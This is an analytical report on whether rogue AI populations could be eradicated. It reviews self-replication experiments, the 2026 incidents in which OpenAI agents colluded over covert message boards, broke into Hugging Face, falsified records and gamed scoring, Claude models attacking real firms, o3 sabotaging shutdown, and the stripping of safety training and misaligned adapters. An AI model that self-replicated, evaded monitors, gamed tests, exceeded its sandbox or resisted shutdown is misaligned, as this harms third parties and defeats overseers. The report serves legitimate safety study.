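Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, called the Anthropic experiment "engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread and that the target machines had no password. According to the Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site, raised similar objections.

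Zhou and Freeman had already conceded much of this. They describe their result as an upper bound on what would happen with real devices, and Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Air and colleagues acknowledge that the Palisade servers had none of the usual defences, such as intrusion detection, and that real websites rarely expose login details for the server in this way. Every machine in the Toronto network was vulnerable, and none ran active security software. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this density of vulnerable machines was artificial, and that they did not test whether the worm could find scattered targets or avoid detection.

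The teams argue that the planted weaknesses are of kinds common on real networks. Air and colleagues add that AI's hacking ability is advancing separately, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. This seems fair. Other tests have shown open models attacking real software, such as GLM-5.3's attacks on slightly outdated versions of Firefox. But nobody has publicly shown an AI completing every stage in one run against defended machines it had to find for itself, and a system that succeeds at each stage separately may still fail when it has to complete them all.

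Air and colleagues distinguish between an AI's ability to copy itself and its tendency to try, and they measured only ability. They cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which saw scores on its self-replication tests rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but reported no spontaneous attempts by models to copy themselves. So these experiments are weak evidence that a new model would start spreading by itself. Kurtzer's point about orders matters less if a person deliberately restarts a rogue AI, because that person can give it the same orders as the researchers did.

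#### Noise and speed

Copying a model is much easier to notice than copying ordinary malware. The largest Qwen model in the Palisade tests is more than 100,000 times as big as Mirai. Moving such a file causes a long burst of traffic, and running the model keeps a GPU busy. Smaller models are less conspicuous. At half a byte per parameter, Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 4 gigabytes, less than many films. Downloading that much would look normal for a TV box, but an internet provider could look for boxes that upload it to a stranger's device, which would be unusual.

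Air and colleagues reply that large transfers and busy GPUs are routine at companies that work with AI. Their agents also used several transfer methods and set up each copy differently, so defenders could not search for a single pattern. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the paper cites a 2024 report from the security firm Mandiant that found the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion.

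If a copy runs for ten days before anyone removes it and spends an hour on each attempt, it can make 240 attempts, and R is above 1 if more than one attempt in 240 succeeds. Against the undefended Palisade server, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 59 runs, even counting refusals as failures. But this calculation assumes that the copy can find 240 suitable servers and that its failed attempts don't get it detected sooner. A company might also notice a busy GPU faster than a typical intrusion, because GPUs are expensive and other people are waiting to use them.

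#### Finding enough machines

Air and colleagues think the shortage of suitable machines is probably the main obstacle to this kind of spread today. A suitable server has to be reachable from the internet, have a flaw the AI can exploit, and have enough GPU memory and disk space for the model. Air and colleagues expect the shortage to ease as capable models shrink and more companies install GPUs. Guan and colleagues point out that millions of GPUs of the classes they used have shipped over the past four years.

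The Toronto design partly gets around the shortage, because one GPU machine can direct agents on many weaker ones. But this also makes the agents dependent on GPU machines. If defenders cleaned every GPU machine and kept it clean, the agents left on cameras and laptops would have nothing to direct them, however many there were. That would be difficult while any GPU machine remained infected, because the worm was designed to redirect requests to those still infected and to reinfect cleaned machines.

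Cheap devices are more plentiful and often badly secured, but an AI that relied on them would be slow. If copies doubled every three days, one copy would take a month to become a thousand. Defenders could use that time to lower R. 量子位 mentions the UK's ban on weak default passwords in connected devices as one measure that would help.

### What new releases supply

Eradicating one of these systems would be harder than eradicating smallpox in one respect, because anyone can download a replacement for the model. Qwen3.5-35B took full control of the Palisade server in 36% of the 25 runs it did not refuse and never produced a working copy. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B, which is the same size and ran on the same type of GPU, took control in 81% of 31 such runs and produced a working copy in 4 (13%). The difference in working copies could be chance, but the difference in break-ins almost certainly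 isn't. Deleting every copy of the older model would not have affected anyone who could get the newer one.

New open-weight models that could replace an eradicated one appear often. Before the second half of 2026, an important one came out every two and a half months on average, and the pace did not slow in that half-year. When Anthropic published its test of GLM-5.2 in October, the stronger GLM-5.3 had already been available for about two months. If authorities took two years to track down the copies of one rogue AI's weights, about ten important new models would come out in that time at the average rate.

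Air and colleagues included closed models in the Palisade study to estimate the most that open models would achieve as they caught up. If open models were about four months behind during that period, they would have reached the level of Opus 4.6 around June 2026. The first to do so may have been too large to run on most machines that an AI could break into, but Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single GPU, had already matched GPT-5.4's success rate.

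Halting new releases would not remove the models that are already available. The Toronto worm ran on a model from 2025, and a good scaffold made up for much of what the model lacked. Existing models may well be enough for badly defended networks. New releases matter more for the harder steps that none of the three studies tested, such as finding suitable machines and getting past active defenders.

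Developers could test whether a model can copy itself before releasing its weights, using the test environment Palisade has published. But Air and colleagues note that two leading companies have moved away from treating self-replication as a trigger for safeguards. OpenAI's safety policy now lists it as a research topic that does not hold up a release, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped it from the thresholds that require stronger protections. Neither policy applies to the Chinese developers who publish most of the best open models.

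### Versions without safety training

Developers train most models to refuse requests for help with break-ins, and this reduced copying in the Palisade tests. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of its runs against the first server. It succeeded in 19% of the runs it didn't refuse, or 7% of all runs. But its refusals were erratic, occurring in none of the 114 runs against the second server and 78% of those against the later ones. Air and colleagues also found that changing how the prompt described the task could prevent refusals.

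Anyone who has the weights can remove this training more permanently. In 2024 Dmitrii Volkov, who later worked on the Palisade study, reported stripping the safety training from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in one minute and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 30 minutes, using a single GPU. Programs such as Heretic have since automated the process. Hobbyists can also download models that others have already modified. Within a week of Llama 3's release in April 2024, Hugging Face had an "uncensored" version called Dolphin, whose makers had left refusals out of its training examples. Such versions of popular models now normally appear within days of release.

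The figures for Qwen3.5-122B suggest that removing its refusals would make it succeed about two and a half times as often on the first server, if it did not become worse at other tasks. Removing refusals may make a model slightly worse at them. The gain would be smaller for Qwen3.6-27B, which refused less, and there would be none for Qwen3.6-35B, which never refused. The Toronto team did not alter its model, so safety training evidently did little to stop that worm.

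A pre-release test that counts refusals as failures would badly underestimate some models' ability to copy themselves. A developer could remove the safety training from its model and test that version, since other people will probably be able to download a similar one within days of release.

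## The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models: similar behaviour in unrelated systems

In the replication experiments, researchers told the agents to spread. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which models broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The companies trained their models separately, so the incidents offer a rough test of whether removing one rogue AI would prevent the next.

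### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must use a particular software flaw to obtain a secret code. The agents had no authorised internet access and were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident on 21 July.

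Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

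Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes without using the intended flaws, but they believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the codes. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check this, so the agents could have submitted the codes and passed.

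METR found that agents often recognised the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part or limited what they did, but most continued. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, some of which were millions of tokens long. They warn that it made mistakes and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

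### What survived the first clean-up

OpenAI had already cleaned up after these agents once. The agents had been leaving messages on an internal server since May, and on 4 July they overloaded it. OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator access and took the server offline. It switched to a new one on 6 July, which erased all the old messages. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

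The models, the impossible tasks and some undiscovered software flaws had survived the rebuild. An internal team had seen the message board in late May, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the board's significance was not apparent to the leaders handling the July response. They treated the incident as a security breach and let the same models continue.

The agents that set up the new board used a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, so the model's weights probably preserved this tendency after the messages were gone. Agents using this model seem to start message boards readily. According to METR, one agent started a board on 8 July, and another independently started a second about five hours later.

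On 19 July, a different unreleased OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. Replacing the first model would therefore not have been enough unless OpenAI had also removed what its agents left behind.

### The Claude incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests, a total of 141,006 runs by the company's count (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations in six runs, four of them against the same organisation.

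The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of tests and training. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no others as serious as these four.

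| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed |
| Unreleased research model | 1 | Broke into a company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real |

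The research model's decision to stop may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

### How much the two cases have in common

Deleting OpenAI's research model could not have prevented the Claude incidents, the first of which happened about six months before the attack on Hugging Face. Deleting the early version of Opus 4.6 in January would not have protected Hugging Face in July either. Neither company's models descended from the other's, so in this limited sense the behaviour re-emerged independently.

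The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents from all the major AI companies acting against their developers' or users' intentions. METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

However, OpenAI and Anthropic had both told their models to hack something and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that some sceptics found the break-ins unsurprising for this reason, and that others thought OpenAI benefited from making its technology seem frightening. OpenAI's later tests partly support the first group, as they found that adding the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task.

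The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. They are more relevant to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can leave out the protective instructions and monitoring. A person who restarted a rogue AI might run it without them.

The two companies also use similar training methods, including reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If these methods caused both sets of incidents, the incidents are not two independent pieces of evidence, and a developer with different methods might avoid the problem. But a shared cause would make re-emergence more likely wherever developers keep using the same methods.

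OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier and worked together, while each Claude run involved a single agent with an internet connection that people had left open. OpenAI's agents also tried to falsify records of their actions to fool the scoring program, whereas Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence. In both cases the models were trying to pass their tests, and neither company found signs of a broader plan to escape.

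Most importantly for eradication, neither company reported a model copying its weights to outside computers to keep itself running. Early on 12 July, many of OpenAI's agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. All eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators had stopped by then, and the attack faded. A self-sustaining population of agents would have kept running after the end of a test.

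The incidents show break-ins re-emerging in unrelated models, which is only part of what a rogue AI population would need. But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down in the months after its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### The developers' explanations

OpenAI identified four contributing patterns: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The first is called *reward hacking*. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as one of the relevant training runs went on.

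The message board then drew in agents that might not have attacked Hugging Face on their own. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined the attack, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The attack spread among agents that were already running, and none of them had to copy a model.

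In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they could see was simulated. It later concluded that it had relied too much on those statements. It now blames *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and *recklessness*, a willingness to cause harm in order to finish a task.

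The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic edited its transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real and reran the model from that point. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but generally continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

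Anthropic found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as training progressed, so the training tasks do not seem to have directly rewarded it. This differs from OpenAI's finding, although the two companies measured different behaviours. The models may have committed similar break-ins for partly different reasons, so a correction that worked for one company's models might not work for the other's.

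### What the companies changed

Both companies have tightened the isolation of their tests. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during tool-using reinforcement learning and tests. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

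The training changes address the behaviour more directly. OpenAI is rewarding models for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken, and teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Anthropic has added more alignment training, which reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. It now also tests models before release on a hacking task that cannot be solved within the permitted limits.

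Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do to real systems. Still, 30% is too high to treat the problem as solved.

Monitoring has a similar weakness. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which examine a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Other safeguards, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would have caught it. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

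### Two different jobs

To end a lineage, investigators have to find its copies. OpenAI was well placed to do this because only a few of its staff had used the research model and the company controlled the computers holding it. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the model's known workloads and locked down the weights. Two days later, it stopped training and running all models derived from the research model. But on 29 July it found another checkpoint (a version saved during training) from the same family and shut that down too.

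OpenAI removed the copies from their original locations and kept them dormant in restricted storage, like the official smallpox stocks. The company also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, along with the message board. If the research model had been open-weight, other people could have held copies that OpenAI could not list or secure.

Even a perfect search would have covered only that lineage. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack but remained publicly available with its normal safeguards. Anthropic's models were unaffected.

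To prevent independent re-emergence, every developer has to change how it trains, tests and releases each new model, much as health authorities have to check each new live polio vaccine. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten important open-weight models come out in two years and each has a 30% chance of being able and inclined to start a rogue AI population. If the chances are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one is dangerous. Cutting the risk per model to 3% lowers the overall chance to 26%.

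If all ten shared the same fault or none did, the overall chance would be only 30% to begin with, and a single improvement in training might protect them all if every developer adopted it. A developer that monitors a closed model can still respond if the training fails, whereas one that has released the weights cannot recall them. The most important decision about an open-weight model is therefore whether to release it.

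## What would have to be deleted: weights, adapters or the surrounding program

OpenAI dealt with its research model by locking up the weights, but the keys and code that the first agents had left in storage also mattered, because they let a different model regain administrator access.

Suppose police seize a server that has been running a rogue AI. They find a 54-gigabyte base model that anyone can download, a 30-megabyte adapter, a popular agent program, and 50 kilobytes of notes on the agent's character, plans and past. To eradicate the AI, they need to know which of these files would bring it back if somebody loaded them elsewhere.

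### The base weights

Nearly all of a rogue AI's ability comes from its base weights. The Toronto worm ran on an unmodified downloaded model, and the Palisade agents copied ordinary Qwen models. With a far weaker model, neither would have achieved much.

Some of a rogue AI's character may also come from the weights. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review research on *personas*, the stable characters that a language model can adopt. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers about medicine, politics and whom to invite to dinner. The code examples are unlikely to have taught it all of this, and Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the malicious patterns were already in the weights and that the training made them easier to reach.

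If the base weights are the rogue AI, the target is large and, while unaltered, easy to recognise. But it may also be a public file that millions of people use lawfully, and a student who used it to check an essay would then be running the rogue AI. Philosophers have objected to identifying an AI with its model because one model behaves in wildly different ways in different conversations.

The case for deleting the weights is stronger when a developer has trained the whole model into its harmful behaviour, as may have happened with OpenAI's research model. If the developer never released those weights, nobody outside the company has a lawful use for them.

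### How an adapter works

Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, so people often train an adapter instead. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the usual method, *low-rank adaptation*. The trainer leaves the base weights unchanged and adds pairs of small matrices (tables of numbers) alongside some of the large ones.

Suppose one step in a model turns 4,096 input numbers into 4,096 output numbers by multiplying them by a matrix W. An adapter of rank 8 adds a matrix A, which reduces the 4,096 inputs to 8 numbers, and a matrix B, which expands those 8 back to 4,096. The model adds the two results together:

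output = W × input + B × A × input

Training changes only A and B. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of added parameters as the rank times the total number of inputs and outputs. At rank 8, that is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536. W has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, so the adapter adds 0.4% to W's parameter count. At rank 1 it would add 8,192 parameters, which take up 16 kilobytes at two bytes each.

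*LoRA* reported that its method could cut the number of trained parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000. That leaves about 17.5 million of the model's 175 billion parameters, which take up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model.

### Small adapters that made models malicious

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they call *emergent misalignment*, which they first reported in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. The model then gave harmful or hostile responses to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, for example asserting that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such responses to the same questions. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code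 when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for insecure code.

Betley and colleagues report that other researchers soon showed that a single rank-1 adapter was enough. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *An Emergent Mirage* by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. The file containing such an adapter can be smaller than a photograph file.

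Beckmann and Butlin explain how so few numbers can change a model's behavior so much. Inside a model, a trait such as malice corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of numbers that the layers pass along. A simple adapter can shift those numbers a fixed distance in that direction in every calculation. Researchers have produced the same change without training by adding the shift directly, and have suppressed it by subtracting the shift.

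However, the effect is not very reliable. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 examples of safe advice made their model behave well again, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They concluded that both the misbehaviour and its reversal depend heavily on superficial features of the training data.

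An adapter's effect also depends on the base model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained 104 adapters, one for each combination of eight open-weight models and 13 sets of examples. They measured how much eight kinds of bad behaviour increased, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the adapters could not reach much of the machinery that passes information from one word to the next. Ministral, the most affected, also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

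These adapters fall far short of a rogue AI, because a model that praises tyranny in answer to a question has not copied itself anywhere. Betley and colleagues also caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

Small adapters can improve a model's abilities as well as change its character. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used a rank-1 adapter to give a 32-billion-parameter model 73–90% of the reasoning performance of a fully retrained version. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) often came close to the performance of full retraining with changes that fit in less than a kilobyte, but this worked well only with large models and reinforcement learning. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a small file could make an ordinary model start spreading.

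### Finding and deleting an adapter

If the adapter is the rogue AI, the authorities have a much better legal target, because they could ban one small file that hardly anyone needs and leave the public model alone. The file would be harder to find, because an adapter is small enough to email and uploaders can give it a meaningless name, as the Civitai archivists did.

Somebody could also merge the adapter into the model by permanently adding B × A to W. The result would be a full-size model with a new hash and no separate adapter file. Investigators who suspected this could subtract the public model's weights from the altered ones. If somebody had merged a rank-8 adapter, every row of the difference would be a weighted sum of the same eight rows, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Storing the merged weights less precisely would make this pattern harder to detect.

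Testing an unknown adapter's behaviour is less dependable. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions that most researchers use, but broader tests showed an increase in discriminatory answers. Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, so a tester who did not know the trigger would probably see nothing wrong.

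Deleting the adapter also leaves a base model that somebody can retrain. Retraining it on the original examples might cost only a few dollars in computing. Different examples might also work, since models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on reckless sports advice ended up with very similar internal changes. The second adapter would then be a case of independent re-emergence, although the people it harmed might not notice any difference.

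### Agents made of text

Some agents need no special weights. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became popular in early 2026, keeps each agent's identity and memory in text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the agent starts every session by reading SOUL.md, a file that describes its personality, values and way of communicating. The agent can use a closed model over the internet.

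*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay published under the name eggsyntax, considers what would happen if such agents began to spread. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. In the essay's harmless example, a user tells an agent to copy itself. The agent rents a server through the user's account, downloads OpenClaw from its public page, copies its files across and starts the program. Both agents can send their requests to the same AI company, so neither needs a GPU.

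An agent with a long history might have a megabyte of text, a millionth of the size of a model with 500 billion parameters. Uploading the text takes about a second and avoids the large file transfer at which Claude Opus 4 usually failed in the Palisade tests.

It also makes the agent dependent on other people's services. Hosting companies can close its server, AI companies can refuse its requests, and payment firms can cut off its money. Investigators might also find a security flaw in the agent program. AI companies are probably in the best position to act while only a few models are good enough to run such an agent for long. If the agent sends SOUL.md with its requests, a company could search those requests for known passages. But the agent can switch to another company, or to an open-weight model on a machine that no AI company monitors.

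The text can also change much more easily than weights. An agent can edit its own files, and edits that help it survive will become more common among its descendants. If each new copy rewrote a random 5% of its text, only about 8% of the original wording would be left after 50 generations. A hash of the first version would stop matching after a single edit. One reader of the essay compared a half-finished removal campaign to the misuse of antibiotics, because the agents that survived would be those best able to resist it.

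The essay describes these agents as less dangerous than models that copy their own weights, and closer to computer viruses. But it predicts that they will arrive sooner, because copying a few text files takes much less skill.

### Moving a personality to another model

If an agent's notes move to a different model, the new agent may not behave like the old one. No one seems to have published a direct test of this, but some indirect evidence suggests that knowledge and plans transfer better than character.

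Another reader of the essay pointed out that Claude plays a fairly narrow range of characters whatever its instructions, unless the user is very good at getting around its training. A third reader ran an OpenClaw agent for research and found that it asked permission before doing almost anything. If a rogue agent moved its notes to a model like this, the model might refuse to follow them. Other models might comply, as the Palisade experiments suggest. Qwen3.5-122B refused in most of its runs against the first server, but Qwen3.6-35B never refused.

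Beckmann and Butlin distinguish a role, which a model plays on the surface, from a persona, which affects its behaviour more deeply. They cite a study in which a helpful assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests, but stopped refusing when the researchers induced the character more deeply. A short description in SOUL.md may produce only a role. A long record of past conversations might produce a persona, since carefully written conversations can push some models into a malicious one without training.

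Changing the model also loses any information the old one had not written out as text. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each earlier fragment of text, and these can include plans. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it began the line, it had already planned to end with "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin imagine a second model taking over once the first has written "His hunger". The second model could not use the first's stored results, so it would have to reprocess the text and might end the line with "habit" instead.

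Given the same text, the original model would recompute almost exactly the same results. A rogue AI restarted with its old weights and a complete record of its activity could therefore continue nearly where it left off. If it were restarted on a different model, it would still have its passwords, contacts and list of targets, but perhaps not the same willingness to use them. It would still belong to the same lineage because it would have inherited the record.

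### When copying the weights is not an escape

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) treat identity as a legal question. To hold an AI agent liable for an act, courts have to know which agent did it. Arbel and colleagues propose counting any set of AI processes that pursues a coherent set of goals as one agent, even if it includes several models.

On this account, an AI that copies its weights to an outside server has not necessarily escaped. The agent may also consist of its memory, its current conversation or a group of cooperating copies, none of which is in the weights file. Its goals may also be about what it does itself. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it, and an AI might likewise not care what its copy achieves.

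Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of o3 itself. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. They infer that some models treat the survival of a copy as partly their own. If so, copying the weights might count as an escape for some AIs but not for others.

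Beckmann and Butlin describe a view on which the weights matter much more. On this "model-persona view", a mind is the set of mechanisms inside a model that produces a particular persona. They imagine a user who becomes attached to a persona called Aura, then loses the account and every conversation in it. If the user later coaxes the same model into the same persona, Aura has in some sense come back. On this view, deleting a rogue AI's notes and memory would not destroy it as long as the model survived. Beckmann and Butlin consider the model-persona view one of three serious candidates and do not choose between them. The main objection to it is that the old and new Aura share no memories.

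Other philosophers locate the mind in the conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people are talking to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory, not to a model or a piece of hardware. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that a character emerges between the user and the AI and can continue even if several models take turns producing it. Beckmann and Butlin, by contrast, think that changing models mid-conversation replaces one mind with another.

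Eradication depends less on which of these views is right than on what somebody could do with the remaining files. A copy can break into the same servers as the old agent even if a court would count it as a new one. For each component, investigators could ask how easily somebody who had all the others could replace it. Anyone can download a public model or agent program again, so deleting those from a seized server achieves little. Somebody who has the training examples can retrain an adapter cheaply. Somebody might also write a new personality file in an afternoon, but they would not know the old agent's passwords or where its other copies were.

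The authorities should therefore focus on deleting the files that are not publicly available, and cancel any passwords and keys in them in case a copy survives.

| Component | Size | Who else uses it | How investigators could recognise it | What remains if they delete only this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public base weights | 54 GB for 27 billion parameters | Possibly millions of lawful users | Hash, or a comparison of the weights | The notes, which another model could use, and an adapter that needs its base model |
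| Retrained or merged weights | Same as the base model | Few people, if any | Differences from the public model | The public model, the training examples and the notes |
| Adapter | Kilobytes to tens of megabytes | Few people, if somebody made it for the rogue AI | Hash, or tests with its base model | A base model that somebody could retrain, and the notes |
| Personality and memory files | About 50 KB, or 1 MB with a long history | Nobody, although ordinary agents have similar files | Known passages, account names and keys | A model with the same abilities and perhaps the same tendencies, but no memory of its plans |
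| Agent program | About 4.7 million words for OpenClaw | Many lawful users | Comparison with the published code | Everything specific to the rogue AI |

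## Who would restart a dormant copy

A dormant copy cannot load itself, so if a rogue AI came back from one, somebody must have restarted it on purpose, started it without knowing what it was, or set up a program that started it. None of these is publicly known to have happened outside a laboratory. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary models and agents, which people have run or tried to save for various reasons.

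### Money, war and amusement

Criminals have the most obvious motive. Somebody used a variant of Mirai in a major attack three weeks after Mirai's source code became public, and a stored AI that could already break into computers might attract the same kind of person. But a newer model would usually be more useful to a criminal, and a rogue AI might ignore the wishes of whoever restarted it. An old copy would appeal to criminals mainly if it came with something hard to replace, such as a working scaffold or access to other people's accounts.

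A government might restart a rogue AI to attack an enemy, or to learn how to defend itself against rogue AIs. No government is known to have done so, but governments have paid for self-spreading software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, China's government paid for a version of PlugX. Governments would be harder to stop than anyone else who might restart a copy, because they have their own data centres and can exempt themselves from their own laws.

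Some people would restart a dormant copy for fun. In April 2023 somebody modified Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model choose its own next steps, and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. The modified program, ChaosGPT, was shown on YouTube. *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* (The Decoder, 2023) called it a macabre or entertaining experiment, depending on the viewer. ChaosGPT got nowhere near its goal. According to Futurism, its plan was to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about them and work out how to include them in its long-term planning.

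ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could have stopped it by closing an account. No company could do that to an open-weight model on the user's own computer. ChaosGPT shows that somebody will entertain an audience by ordering an agent to kill people. It is weaker evidence that the same person would do this with a capable agent, because the joke depended on ChaosGPT having no real chance of succeeding.

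An ideologue might restart a rogue AI hoping that it would succeed. There is no known case of this, but a few people do want mass destruction. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

### The campaign to save GPT-4o

People may restart a dormant copy out of affection more often than malice. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from May 2024, and many users liked its warm, informal manner. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

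OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. By then, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) calculated in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this could be about 100,000 people. The organisers of the *Save GPT-4o* petition thought the percentage was misleading, because OpenAI had been switching users to GPT-5 automatically and did not let free users choose GPT-4o.

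The campaign was still going in October, by which time 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o available, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). In February more than thirty people had held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, bringing hundreds of paper cranes. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version. It argued that OpenAI's 2024 assessment had rated GPT-4o as low-risk for hacking, biological threats and autonomy. If OpenAI would not decide yet, the coalition wanted it to promise at least not to delete the weights. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded.

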